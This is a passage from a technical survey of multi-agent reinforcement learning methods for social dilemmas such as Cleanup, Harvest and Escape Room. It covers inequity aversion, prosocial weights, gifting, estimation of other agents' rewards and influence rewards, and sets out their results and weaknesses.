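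The damage done by delaying the penalties supports the view that inequity aversion acts as an early warning, linking an action to its harm to the group before the apples run out. If the penalties worked only by reducing the total reward from defecting over an episode, a delay should have done less damage, because a late penalty still reduces that total, though discounting weakens its effect.

However, a delay weakens the warning and can also discourage useful behaviour. By the time the penalty arrives, an agent that was overeating may have moved on to something useful, such as cleaning, and it will then learn to do less of that. The test shows that the penalty must arrive close to the behaviour that caused it. It does not show that early warning is enough without a change in payoffs, because the reward includes both in every condition.

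### Buttons modelled on the Dictator game

Economists often measure concern for others with the Dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. Hughes and colleagues built three small grid games to see whether their agents would make similar sacrifices. In each game, two agents collect apples in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button.

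- In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can press a button that moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the other room.
- In Give apples, both agents have apples, but the left agent starts with twice as many. It can press a button that adds apples to the right room at no cost to its own supply.
- In Take apples, the left agent again starts with twice as many apples. The right agent can press a button that removes all the uneaten apples from the left room, but it doesn't get them.

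The selfish baseline agents did not press the buttons. Agents with an aversion to being ahead pressed them significantly more often in Dictate apples and Give apples, even though pressing in Dictate apples could only reduce their own extrinsic reward. Because the button moves all the remaining apples at once, the amount an agent gives depends on how long it eats before pressing. Agents with an aversion to being behind pressed the button in Take apples, although this only made the other agent lose apples and gained them none.

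These results show that the agents learn the behaviour the formula rewards, including giving at a loss to themselves. They aren't independent evidence that the agents resemble people, because Fehr and Schmidt designed the formula to fit experiments of this kind. The penalty that improved outcomes in Harvest also has a drawback. In Take apples, where nobody is overharvesting, it leads an agent to destroy apples simply because another agent has more.

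### Exploitation and the mix of agents

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with an aversion to being ahead can be exploited. If such an agent cleans the river, selfish agents can eat the apples that grow without helping to clean. The formula partly limits this, because the penalty disappears once the agent is no longer ahead of anyone, and it then has no fairness motive to keep cleaning. They also acknowledge that the designer must decide how many agents get which penalty. The two games need different mixes, so this setting must be tuned for each.

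A NeurIPS referee for the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked what the method was for. The referee argued that a designer who controls all the agents could train them on their joint reward, while one who controls only some would be deploying agents that are "very exploitable". If the aim was to study how motives for fairness evolve, the referee wanted to see what each type of agent earned in a mixed group, since selection would favour the type that earned more. Another referee doubted that the results would hold beyond the chosen games and settings. The published paper presents the work mainly as a step towards explaining human cooperation, a purpose that does not require the agents to be useful as products.

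The benefits also depend on the details of training. When Mohamed and colleagues reran the method in 2026, a strong penalty for being ahead made agents in Cleanup stop eating, and inequity-averse agents in Harvest either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

The formula treats any gap between two traces as a sign of unfairness. This makes sense when all agents have the same abilities and opportunities, but otherwise a gap can appear even if everyone cooperates. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied how inequity aversion affects such unequal groups. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which prisoner B has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with A's first.

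| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **A defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

B is behind in all four cells, and defecting narrows the gap by three years whatever A does. An aversion to being behind therefore adds 3α to the one-year advantage that B already gets from defecting. A is always ahead, and cooperating narrows the gap by three years but adds a year to A's sentence. A therefore cooperates whenever β is above one third, even if B defects. The fairness penalties make B more likely to defect and A easier to exploit. When A cooperates and B defects, they serve eight years in total, instead of the seven they would serve if both cooperated.

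Demir and colleagues make three changes. They first compare each agent with its own range of outcomes. If eᵢ is an agent's trace, and eᵢᵐⁱⁿ and eᵢᵐᵃˣ are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, the normalised trace is

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ).

Under the same scaling, the prisoners in the prison example each stand at 0.67 if both cooperate and at 0.33 if both defect. If B defects while A cooperates, B stands at 1 and A at 0, so the formula now penalises B for being ahead. B therefore no longer has a fairness motive to abandon mutual cooperation.

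They also multiply each agent's α and β by a weight φᵢ, which is meant to hold agents with greater advantages or influence to a higher standard. The last change is that agents no longer know every trace at all times, as they did in the original method. An agent gets the current traces only of agents it can see, and for the rest it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. Agents must still communicate, but the method no longer needs a central record of everyone's rewards.

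The experiments use two games. In Coins, a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. In an unequal version, one agent earns 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. The high earner loses 3 points when the other agent takes one of its coins, and the low earner loses 1. In another version, when one of the agents takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

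The Harvest experiments use ten agents and a beam that, as in the original game, removes its target instead of fining it. In one version, five agents earn 1.5 points per apple and five earn 0.5. In another, all earn 1 point, but five have a wider beam. Demir and colleagues confirmed with Schelling diagrams that all four unequal games were still social dilemmas. They then trained independent Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action, with ten runs per condition. The baselines were selfish learners, inequity-averse learners, and learners with a social value orientation. This last group has a target angle for the ratio between others' average trace and their own, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target. The target here was 45°, which means equality.

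In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents picked up coins of both colours and their average return fell to zero. Ordinary inequity aversion led to some cooperation but worked poorly for the high earner. With the modified version, both agents learned to collect only their own coins. The proportion of own coins is more informative than the group's total points, because a coin in the low earner's colour adds 0.5 points to the total whether the low earner takes it or the high earner defects and takes it (1.5 − 1).

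In Harvest with unequal rewards, ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The high earners' sustainability score was high, but only half of the group was still harvesting. The low earners probably stopped because the constant large penalties masked the effect of single apples on learning. The formula itself doesn't favour standing still, since an agent that is behind reduces its penalty with every apple it eats. With social value orientation, both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game, so the low earners were aiming at them. The modified rewards removed this gap and kept both types harvesting.

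Results were similar when agents had unequal abilities. In Coins, the modified agents learned to cooperate much faster than ordinary inequity-averse agents. In Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion raised returns compared with selfish learning but widened the gap between agents with wide and normal beams. The modified version closed this gap.

The results are strong evidence that raw equality can be a harmful target. It is less clear which of the three changes fixes this, because the experiments compare all three together with the original methods. The combined method also has more settings to tune. In Harvest, with α = 3 and β = 0.05, φ was 4 for low earners and 6 for high earners. In Coins, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, φ was 4 for low earners and 12 for high earners. The multipliers probably need to be this large partly because normalised gaps can never exceed 1, which makes the penalties smaller.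 Demir and colleagues suggest that agents might learn these weights in future, but for now the designer has to know in advance which agents have the advantage.

One weakness of the normalisation is that it uses the range an agent has actually experienced, not the range it could have reached. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples will have a low maximum, so a poor result can count as a good one for that agent, and the comparison will not show its deprivation.

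### Fairness combined with a share in the partner's reward

Inequity aversion depends only on the gaps between agents. If everyone's trace rises by the same amount, the penalties stay the same, so the social term itself gives no reason to make the whole group richer. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for fairness with a direct interest in the partner's reward. They call the result altruistic and fairness preference, or AFP. With two agents and a prosocial weight p, agent i's utility is

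uᵢ = ((1 − p)Rᵢ^ρ + pRⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two agents' discounted returns from the present step onwards. The formula requires positive returns, so Wei and colleagues apply it separately to the positive and negative parts. At ρ = 1, the utility is a weighted average of the two returns and doesn't reward equality. (Their text gives this value as ρ = 0, which doesn't match the formula.) As ρ falls, the lower return counts for more, and at very large negative values of ρ only the lower return matters.

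Suppose that p is 0.7 and the agents can either get 5 each or get 1 and 9. At ρ = 1, the agent that would get 1 has a utility of 6.6 from the unequal outcome and 5 from the equal one, so it does better by letting its partner take 9. At ρ = 0.2, the unequal outcome gives the poorer agent a utility of only 5.1 and the richer agent 2.2, so the poorer agent is almost indifferent and the richer one now has a strong reason to share.

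AFP also differs from inequity aversion in its timing. Inequity aversion uses a trace of past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river appears poor even if apples are about to grow for it. AFP uses the returns that follow an action, and the agent learns from the resulting utility instead of its own return. The agent that cleaned therefore gets credit for later apples, but it again has to learn from delayed consequences, the problem that inequity aversion was supposed to ease.

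Wei and colleagues tested AFP with two agents in both games. They made Cleanup harder by making the cleaning beam fail half the time, and ran each method ten times for 50,000 episodes. AFP used p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. In the baselines, agents learned from their own reward, from the average of both rewards, or with inequity aversion. In the table, equality and evenness of cleaning range from 0, when one agent gets or does everything, to 1, when the two are equal. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode.

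| Reward in Cleanup | Collective return | Equality | Evenness of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| AFP | 310 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

Agents that learned from the average reward cleaned almost as much in total as the AFP agents, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The AFP groups earned about 60% more reward per cleaning action, possibly because a single eater can't collect apples as fast as two agents that both clean and eat. With a reliable cleaning beam, both AFP agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion and none for the other baselines.

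Two-player Cleanup is an easier dilemma than the five-player game. Even with purely selfish learners, one agent cleaned in every run, probably because a cleaner with only one rival can eat some of the apples it produces. An equality of 0.34 corresponds to a split of about 83% to 17%. The test therefore mostly measures how well two agents divide the work, and it can't show that AFP would get a larger group to start cleaning.

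Wei and colleagues then varied the two parts of the preference separately. With ρ fixed at 0.6, raising p, the weight on the partner's reward, from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the total amount of river cleaning. But at the highest values of p, both rewards and work became very unequal, as one would expect from agents that care little about their own return. With p fixed at 0.7, they lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2, which strengthens the concern for fairness. Total cleaning stayed about the same, but both the work and the rewards became more even.

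In two-player Harvest, AFP with ρ = 0.6 reached a collective return of 720, against 580 for the average reward, 490 for selfish learners and 430 for inequity aversion. These figures come from one random seed per method, so they are much weaker evidence than the Cleanup results. Equality was at least 0.88 under every method, which left little inequality for a fairness preference to correct. Wei and colleagues also tried five agents, varying only ρ, and found no significant difference between values from 1 to −1. At −10, where the lowest return largely determines the utility, performance improved, but the agents still overharvested. In two-agent groups, by contrast, a higher prosocial weight prevented the decline.

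Wei and colleagues note that AFP agents rarely punish free-riders. Every agent in their groups had the same preference. At p = 0.7, an agent gives more weight to its partner's return than to its own, so a selfish partner could probably leave it to do all the cleaning.

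## Experiments with a share in others' rewards

A prosocial weight gives an agent a share in the others' rewards, whether its own reward is higher or lower than theirs. By the Stag Hunt theorem, raising this weight in just one of two learners makes the pair more likely to end up hunting together. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested whether this also holds for agents that learn by trial and error, for larger groups, and for games with many possible policies.

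### One prosocial agent in a pair or a group

The first experiment used a two-player Stag Hunt with a reward of 2 for hunting together, a reward of 1 for foraging, and a varying loss for hunting alone. The agents learned by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it has led to high rewards. Each agent was either selfish or prosocial, meaning that it weighted both players' rewards equally (p = 0.5). Selfish pairs often failed to learn to hunt when the loss from hunting alone was large. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither change guaranteed a good outcome.

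In groups of five, the effect depended on who played with whom. Each agent chose one action per round and used it with all its partners. In a star network, a central agent plays with four others, who don't play with one another. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group learned to hunt. In a fully connected group, where everyone plays with everyone, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and even several might not help.

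The payoffs explain the difference. An outer agent in the star has one partner, the centre, so it does well to hunt whenever the centre does. In the fully connected group, each agent has four partners. If an agent loses 2 points for hunting alone, it needs at least three of them to hunt with it to score as well as it would by foraging.

Coordination was even harder in the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Everyone does best if all choose 5, but any effort above the group's lowest is wasted. Groups coordinated poorly even when all five players were prosocial and A was high.

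Suppose A is 2 and a prosocial agent gives half the weight to its own payoff and half to the group's average. Raising its effort by one unit is worthwhile if there is at least a 30% chance that it alone is holding the group back, compared with 50% for a selfish agent. This requires all four others to have chosen a higher effort, so if they choose independently, each must do so with a probability of at least 74%, compared with 84% for a selfish agent. The prosocial weight lowers the required probability for each of the others only slightly, and agents that start from random behaviour are unlikely to reach it.

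### Games that agents have to explore

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of neural networks on four games with larger sets of policies. Three of the games took place on a 5-by-5 grid.

- In Markov Stag Hunt, an agent gets 1 point for a plant. Two agents that step on the stag together get 5 each, but an agent that does so alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
- In a plant-picking game, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. (They call this game Harvest, but it is not the orchard game described earlier.)
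- In Escalation, the agents get 1 point each whenever they step onto a marked square together. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.

The fourth game was a version of the Atari game Pong with rules similar to Escalation's. Both players got 1 point for every hit, and when one missed the ball, the other received a penalty that grew with the number of hits. The agents learned to play it from the pixels on the screen.

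Prosocial weights generally improved coordination in these games. Making only one agent prosocial helped in the plant-picking game, because agents that move at random often come across mature plants, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. It helped little in Markov Stag Hunt. There the stag chases one agent and is likely to catch it alone, which brings a loss, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join the hunt to spare its partner that loss. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt. They hardly ever stepped on it together by chance, so they could rarely learn from the joint success that a prosocial weight makes more attractive.

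### Caring about others and paying them

A prosocial weight changes only the reward of the agent that has it, so a partner that gains by defecting still gains. An agent can instead give reward to others, which changes the rewards they learn from and lets the giver remain selfish. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prefer this approach because designers can't always force agents to be prosocial. They found that selfish agents reached the better equilibrium of risky coordination games more often when they could give away some of their reward.

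In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents in Harvest a second beam, which split a gift of 1 point among the agents in range. When the giver lost the point, the group avoided the long collapse in harvests that other groups went through. The collapse still happened when gifts came from a separate budget, without the giver losing points. The success probably came less from generosity than from agents learning early to aim the beam that removes rivals, which later kept the number of harvesters down. They learned this because random exploration early in training made them give points away, which gave them an incentive to shoot anyone within range of the gifting beam. By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving.

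When one agent rewards another, the recipient's behaviour changes only after many learning updates, often in later episodes, so an agent that learns by ordinary trial and error doesn't connect the rewards it gives with their later benefits. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a separate network that sets the rewards it gives to others. Training adjusts this network to increase the giver's own extrinsic reward, minus a penalty for giving, by calculating how a given reward changes the recipient's next policy update and how the updated policy then affects the giver's extrinsic reward. In two-player Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward came close to that of a pair trained centrally on the joint reward. However, the giver must know or estimate how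 the recipient learns and what rewards it gets to calculate these effects.

### Estimating what others receive

Prosocial weights and fairness penalties also depend on the other agents' rewards, which are usually private outside a simulation. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues proposed a way around this. During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of all the others, but only its own rewards. It trains a model fᵢ to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to agent j's experience:

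r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′),

where oⱼ and oⱼ′ are agent j's observations before and after its action aⱼ. An agent that has eaten apples, for example, learns that moving onto an apple is followed by 1 point. When another agent moves onto one, the model predicts 1 point for that agent too.

This recovers the other agent's true reward only if every agent receives the same reward for the same events. Otherwise, the estimate is what agent i would have received in agent j's place. Agent i must also have experienced the rewarded events itself. An agent that only cleans would soon have no recent examples of eating, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training the model on them.

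The agent adds up its estimates for each other agent in a separate trace and uses the traces in a standard social term. Mohamed and colleagues tried three such terms: inequity aversion, a benevolent term that adds a multiple of the others' average trace to the agent's reward, and a form of social value orientation that uses an angle to weigh the others' outcomes against the agent's own.

### The reward or the policy update

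Mohamed and colleagues also tried two ways of using the social term in learning. The first, which is the usual one, adds the term to the agent's reward. The critic then learns to predict this combined reward, and the agent learns to avoid situations where the social term will be low.

The second leaves the reward and the critic alone and changes how strongly each action counts in the policy update. In an ordinary actor-critic learner, this depends only on how the agent's own results compare with its critic's predictions. In the modified version, agent i also uses its own critic Vᵢ to score what happened to agent j:

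δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(oⱼ′) − Vᵢ(oⱼ).

The score is positive if agent j's situation turned out better than agent i's critic predicted. With the benevolent term, the weight on agent i's action is its own score plus α times the average of the others' scores, after smoothing and rescaling. If agent i strips a patch of apples in Harvest, its critic assigns lower values to nearby agents' positions. Their scores become negative, which makes agent i less likely to strip a patch again.

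Inequity aversion did not work well in the policy update, where being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores and does not lower the agent's return. When the penalty is part of the reward, the agent loses return for every step it spends ahead, so it can learn to avoid being ahead. Benevolence doesn't require comparing agents, and it worked at least about as well in the update as in the reward. In Cleanup, using it in the update led to lower production but a more even division.

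A further addition, the look-ahead, also counts expected future rewards, since traces alone make an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor. With the look-ahead, agent i compares the levels

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + wγVᵢ(oⱼ′), where w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ).

Here eᵢⱼ is the estimated trace, and the second part is the return that agent i's critic predicts from agent j's new position. The factor w puts both parts on the same scale. If γ is 0.99 and γλ is 0.9, an agent that earns a steady 0.1 points per step has a trace of 1 and a predicted return of 10, and w is 0.1. Inequity penalties depend on differences between agents, so the look-ahead helps a cleaner only if the critic predicts a higher return from the cleaner's position than from that of an agent in the orchard.

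### Escape Room

Yang and colleagues introduced the simplest of the three test games, Escape Room. In the version that Mohamed and colleagues used, five agents choose at each step whether to stay, pull a lever or go to a door. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent at the door gets 10 points. The group does best when three agents pull the lever and two go to the door, which gives 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 points.

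Plain learners never learned to pull the lever, because pulling it rewards only another agent. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead reached 17 in all eight test runs, as did agents that saw the true rewards. Agents with the benevolent term in the policy update averaged 15.7. Agents with the benevolent term in the reward but no look-ahead never opened the door, so they had no rewarded exits from which to learn what an exit was worth.

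With the right settings, the method reached the optimum at every group size tested, from two to twelve agents. Only three of sixteen versions came within 10% of the optimum with five agents, and only two did with seven or more. The benevolent term in the policy update failed completely with twelve agents. This method averages all the other agents' scores, so the effect of one agent's action on any one of them counts for less as the group grows.

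### Who does the cleaning

Cleanup shows more clearly who bears the cost of cooperation. Mohamed and colleagues measured the collective return, the return of the poorest agent and the Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns. If five agents share 1,530 apples equally, the Nash welfare is 306. If four of them share the apples and the fifth gets none, it falls to about 116. (They add 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtract it afterwards, so that a single zero does not make the whole measure zero.)

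The table shows averages over eight runs with five agents. The settings were those that gave the highest collective return in separate runs. If all agents cleaned equally, the two poorest would do 40% of the cleaning.

| Social term | Others' rewards | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 248 | 37 | 5 | – |
| Benevolent, in the reward | True | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 96% |
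| Benevolent, in the update | Estimated | 1,286 | 214 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity aversion, in the reward | True | 964 | 178 | 96 | 71% or more |
| Inequity aversion, in the reward, with look-ahead | Estimated | 1,353 | 270 | 252 | 51% |

The benevolent group with true rewards split into agents that ate and agents that cleaned. The agent that ate the most took a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. A benevolent agent's social term rewards it equally whichever of the others eats an apple, so the term gives it no incentive to influence how the others divide the apples. An agent that only cleans also gets a steady learning reward from the apples the others eat, so it has no reason to stop cleaning.

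The inequity-averse group with estimated rewards produced about 12% fewer apples but shared them and the work far more evenly. Its poorest agent got nearly the average return of 271. The difference in production is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93), but the difference for the poorest agent is far larger than the variation between runs. A group that used social value orientation with true rewards produced even more apples (1,710) and also left its poorest agent with nothing.

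Whether this inequality matters depends on what the points stand for. If one company owns all five agents, it may care only about the total. But if each agent works for a different person, the cleaner's owner gets nothing, even though the group looks like the most successful one.

The look-ahead probably explains the advantage of the group with estimated rewards, so the fairer result does not show that agents are better off without access to true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that cleans look further behind than it is, but they compared true rewards without the look-ahead to estimates with it. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled production in the group with estimated rewards, so without it that group produced fewer than the 964 apples that the group with true rewards produced.

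Sharing the work also reduced the total harvest more in a larger group. With seven agents, the benevolent group with true rewards collected 2,609 apples, but two agents got none. Inequity aversion with estimated rewards produced the best result for the poorest agent, 116 apples, but the group collected only 1,069. With three agents, the group using inequity aversion collected more apples with true rewards (820) than with estimates and the look-ahead (664), and its poorest agent also got more.

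### One agent takes most of the harvest

In seven-agent Harvest, the benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 apples, compared with 211 for plain learners, which had no social term. But a single benevolent agent took about 560 of the 657, and the poorest averaged less than 1, while the poorest plain learner got 28. With estimated rewards in the policy update, the group collected 416 apples and the poorest agent got 8 or 9. This was fairer than with true rewards, but the poorest agent still did worse than the poorest plain learner.

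Estimating rewards was also harder in this game. The reward model relied on image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point penalty for being hit by the beam dominated the reward model's training.

Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended at an average collective return of −1,935. Agents can only get such a score by fining one another, but one run probably accounts for nearly all of it. The 95% interval extends 4,576 points in either direction, which is almost exactly what eight runs would give if seven ended near zero and one near −15,500. At 51 points per hit, that one run would have had about 300 hits per episode. Most runs therefore probably failed because agents almost stopped harvesting, while constant firing was rare but lowered the return far more. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards kept harvesting and reached 271, partly because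 tuning had selected a weaker penalty for being behind, which gave them less reason to fire.

The estimates did not prevent negative returns in larger groups. With nine agents in Harvest, the average return was −5,735 for inequity aversion with estimates and −3,770 for the benevolent term in the policy update. Almost every group of this size with a social term had a large negative average return.

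Nash welfare can be misleading here too. In seven-agent Harvest, a control group whose agents rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else's had the highest Nash welfare. They collected 302 apples, and the poorest agent got 31. A designer therefore needs to consider the collective return, the poorest agent's return and the division of work together.

In *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), Dong, Li and colleagues tried to build this balance into training. They let agents choose whether to join a federation, a group that pools its members' policies. The federation trains one shared policy for a high average reward and another for small differences between agents, and it pulls each member's own policy towards both. In a second version, agents exchange only policy parameters or updates with members of local groups, so no agent has to reveal its rewards.

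In Cleanup and Harvest with three and five agents, both versions earned higher collective returns than inequity aversion or learning from the average reward, while the spread of rewards stayed small relative to their mean. In three simpler resource games, agents that stayed out of the federation earned less than members, which gives selfish agents a reason to join. However, the spread of rewards doesn't measure how the agents divide the work.

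*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) instead builds the balance into each agent's utility by defining it on the logarithms of payoffs. An extra apple then counts for more if it goes to an agent that has few. The Nash welfare favours balanced outcomes for the same reason.

### Taking turns at the lever

In Escape Room, at least one agent has to lose a point every time the door opens. In the successful groups, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and got −1 each, while the other two got 10 each. The agents could share this loss only by changing roles between episodes.

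Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's average returns over many past episodes, using estimates for the other agents. If an agent has been ahead, the program reduces the gains that agent learns from, which makes leaving through the door less attractive to it. Among inequity-averse agents, this raised the poorest agent's average return above zero, to 1.27 points per episode, and all five agents left through the door in some episodes. All eight runs showed this pattern, but the collective return fell from 17 to about 13.

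The agents shared the role but did not coordinate. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. Exactly three pulled 18% of the time, the rate expected if they chose independently. In tests with benevolent agents, replacing the private ledgers with a shared record of true returns barely changed the result, because the agents still had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

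### Agents with different values

Self-reference assumes that an apple is worth the same to every agent. To test what happens when it isn't, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five Cleanup agents. The other three still valued an apple at 1 point and used that value to estimate everyone's rewards.

The estimates still led to fairer outcomes than the true rewards. With the benevolent term, the poorest agent got 101 points instead of 1, and with inequity aversion, it got 224 instead of 117. But the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they got about twice the return. Agents that could see the true rewards did not act on this difference in values either, so the experiment can't show how much harm wrong estimates might do.

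### When agents see only part of the map

In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also tuned and trained new agents that saw only the 15-by-15 grid of squares around them. In the full-view Cleanup experiment, the fairest method was inequity aversion with estimated rewards and the look-ahead. With the limited view, agents using this method collected no apples. Giving them a memory raised the total to only about 400.

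The problem was the look-ahead, not the reward estimates, which still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 or more. Without the look-ahead, the agents collected 111 apples on average. Adding it to inequity-averse agents with true rewards cut their harvest from 573 apples to zero. Each agent's critic had to value another agent's position from a small window on a different part of the map. Its errors probably created false gaps between the agents, which they gave up reward to close.

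The benevolent term in the policy update, which does not use the look-ahead, continued to work. Agents trained with it collected about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, as many as with a full view. With memory, they collected 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare of any method. True rewards still gave a higher total, 2,196, but again left the poorest agent with nothing. In Harvest, the update method collected 646 apples without memory, and agents with memory did worse. When Mohamed and colleagues trained the agents with memory for twice as long, only the benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving. One of their settings left the poorest agent better off than any method with estimated rewards did.

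The partial view also weakens the answer to the privacy objection. When every agent sees the whole map, their observations differ only in where they are centred. With a small window, agent i has to receive what agent j saw from j's position, which i could not have learned by watching from a distance. Rival car makers may be as unwilling to share their camera recordings as their reward functions.

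## Experiments with rewards for influencing others

An influence reward requires information only about how other agents behave, whereas a prosocial weight or a fairness penalty requires an agent to know or estimate the rewards others receive. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced the influence reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a bonus for actions that change what other agents do. They hypothesized that agents with this bonus would learn to coordinate, and that this would help them in social dilemmas.

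### How the influence reward works

Suppose agent j can see agent i's action before choosing its own. After agent i acts, the program calculates agent i's influence on agent j in three steps.

1. It takes the probabilities of agent j's possible actions, given what agent i actually did.
2. It recalculates these probabilities for the other actions that agent i could have taken, keeping agent j's observation and memory the same. It then averages over all of agent i's possible actions, weighting each by how likely agent i was to choose it. The average describes how agent j would act if it did not know agent i's choice.
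3. It measures how far the probabilities from step 1 differ from the average in step 2, and adds the result to agent i's reward.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)), which is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. Summed over the other agents, the influence reward is

cᵢ = Σⱼ D[p(aⱼ | aᵢ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)],

where sⱼ is agent j's situation and p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the average from step 2. Agent i learns from uᵢ = rᵢ + wcᵢ, where w is the weight on influence.

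For example, suppose agent i either walks to the orchard or stands still, each with probability 0.5. Agent j goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 if agent i walks there and 0.3 if it stands still, so the average is 0.6. Walking then earns agent i an influence reward of

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23,

and standing still earns 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.18. If agent j went to the orchard with probability 0.6 whatever agent i did, both rewards would be zero.

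The average of these two rewards, about 0.21, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a given situation s, it is

I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | s) = Σ p(aᵢ | s) D[p(aⱼ | aᵢ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s)],

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions. An agent that maximises its expected influence reward therefore maximises this quantity. Jaques and colleagues reward each action for its own divergence instead of using the average, because the agent can then learn more easily which of its actions had an effect.

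An agent that always does the same thing has no influence by this measure, because its actual action is also its average one. An agent can earn the most from rare actions. If agent i walks to the orchard only 20% of the time, and agent j responds as before, agent i earns 0.51 for walking and 0.03 for standing still. The reward favours behaviour that varies and that others respond to, and a signal needs both properties.

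### Influence through actions

Jaques and colleagues first tested the influence reward in a small game in which one agent was trapped in a box. The other agent could open the box or eat apples, which never ran out. A selfish agent never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. Releasing the trapped agent brings influence because a free agent has more ways to respond. But the only special action was helpful, so the test could not show whether the agent would also have gained influence by doing harm.

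The main experiments used five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Jaques and colleagues searched at random for good settings, then ran the best setting for each method with five random seeds. In the first experiment, the program read the other agents' policies directly to calculate influence. Agents with the influence reward, or influencers, chose their actions first at each step, so influence ran in one direction only. The other agents could respond to those actions even when the influencers were out of view. The best setting had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, it also rewarded the agents that the influencer affected.

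In both games, agents with the influence reward achieved a significantly higher collective return than selfish agents. Part of the gain came from seeing other agents' actions, since control agents that could see them but had no influence reward also did better than ordinary selfish agents. The influence reward increased the return further.

In one successful Cleanup group, the influencer learned to signal by moving only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered as they waited for apples to grow. When it set off towards an apple that a neighbour could not see, the neighbour became more likely to go that way too. When it did not head for the orchard, an agent at the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees and report a similar effect in Harvest.

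One would expect this from the formula, since other agents have little reason to respond to the movements of an agent that wanders all the time. It is less clear how much the signal helps to solve the dilemma. Knowing that there is an apple helps an agent eat, but someone still has to clean the river. The group may benefit more from knowing that there are no apples, because this gives an agent that is cleaning the river a reason to continue.

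### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, each agent also sent one symbol per step, which all the others received at the next step. The symbols had no fixed meaning. Selfish agents usually don't learn to use such a channel, because a sender gains nothing directly from being informative.

Each agent had one policy for acting and a separate message policy for choosing symbols. The acting policy learned only from the extrinsic reward. The message policy received an influence reward based on how much its symbols changed the other agents' next actions. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message policy on the influence reward alone.

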